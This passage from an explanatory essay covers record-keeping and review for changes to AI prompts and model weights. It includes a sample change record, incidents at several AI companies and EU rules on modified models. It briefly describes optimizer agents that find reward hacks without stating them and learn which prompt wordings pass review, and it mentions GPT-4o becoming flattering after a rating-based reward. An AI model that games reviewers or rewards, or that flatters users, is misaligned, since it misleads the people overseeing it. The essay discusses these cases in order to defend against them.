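This argument rests on arithmetic, and the effect could be much smaller at the real rates. It would be weak if optimizer models almost never found a hack without stating it, and stronger if the reviewer's objections went back into the search. Hope, for instance, keeps a lasting record of the problems that reviewers raise and proposes repairs. That should mostly lead to better edits, but an agent could also learn from the record which wordings pass review.

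The best response to a prompt that states a hack is to fix the grader and run the search again. Once a five-star rating no longer overrides the check on the refund amount, the exception earns no reward, whether or not a prompt states it. Rerunning the search under the same reward keeps the incentive and discards the prompt that revealed it. The shop should also count how many prompts the reviewer rejected before approving one, and test the approved prompt on new tickets with a different grader. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest using several independent measures and investigating when they disagree.

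### What a change record needs

A reviewer needs more than the new text. For the shop's assistant, a usable record of one change might look like this:

```
Change 214, support assistant
Diff:       deletes "If the customer threatens to leave a bad
            review, pay the full amount at once, whatever it is."
Author:     proposed by an employee, approved by a second one
Evidence:   tickets 3108 and 3342 (240 dollars paid after a threat)
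Input:      fingerprint of the complete text sent to the model
Model:      exact version, token limit, other settings
Tests:      1,000 new tickets, including 200 with threats;
            results before and after the change
Rejected:   2 earlier versions, with reasons
Undo:       restore version 213
```

A diff shows what changed in a prompt, but the July incident at xAI is a reason to record the model's complete input too, because the program around the model may add its own text. Recording who wrote a change helps when it turns out to be unauthorized, or when an optimizer model wrote it and nobody can explain it. Recording the evidence for a change lets a later reader check whether the problem it was meant to fix ever existed.

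The model version belongs in the record because the same prompt can work differently in another model. After its 2026 problems, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. It also planned gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make the agent less capable.

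A review record is useful only if it describes the version that goes live. Ouroboros, the system that runs Hope, uses fingerprint checks for this, and it can't record a clean pass if too few reviewers took part. Restoring a previously reviewed version needs no new review, which is sensible in an emergency. The exemption is riskier if the underlying model has changed since the original review, because nobody has reviewed the old text with the new model.

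Developers can keep the same record for a weight update, but the diff is unreadable, so they can list the changes to the training instead. For GPT-4o, the list would have included the new reward based on users' ratings, and a reader might have asked whether people tend to reward flattery. OpenAI admits that its release notes did not say enough about the changes. Even with a full list, readers would have had to guess how the changes would combine to affect the model's behavior.

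### Rules on modified models

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, as quoted by the news site PYMNTS, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. It would therefore not have applied to OpenAI's own update of GPT-4o.

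A prompt change almost certainly falls outside these rules because it doesn't alter the model or use any training compute. The shop's adapter almost certainly does too, because training it takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. The threshold depends on the amount of training compute, not on how readable the change is or how much it affects the model's behavior.

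The EU's AI Act also has rules for whole AI systems, which include the prompts and code around a model. The newsletter datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that another company can become subject to a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk. A new prompt could change a system's purpose in this way without any change to the weights, for example if someone rewrote the support assistant's instructions so that it ranked job applicants.

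It is less clear how much a prompt has to change before it counts as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines for that term, and that lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. For now, the companies that change prompts largely decide whether anyone keeps a record of the changes.
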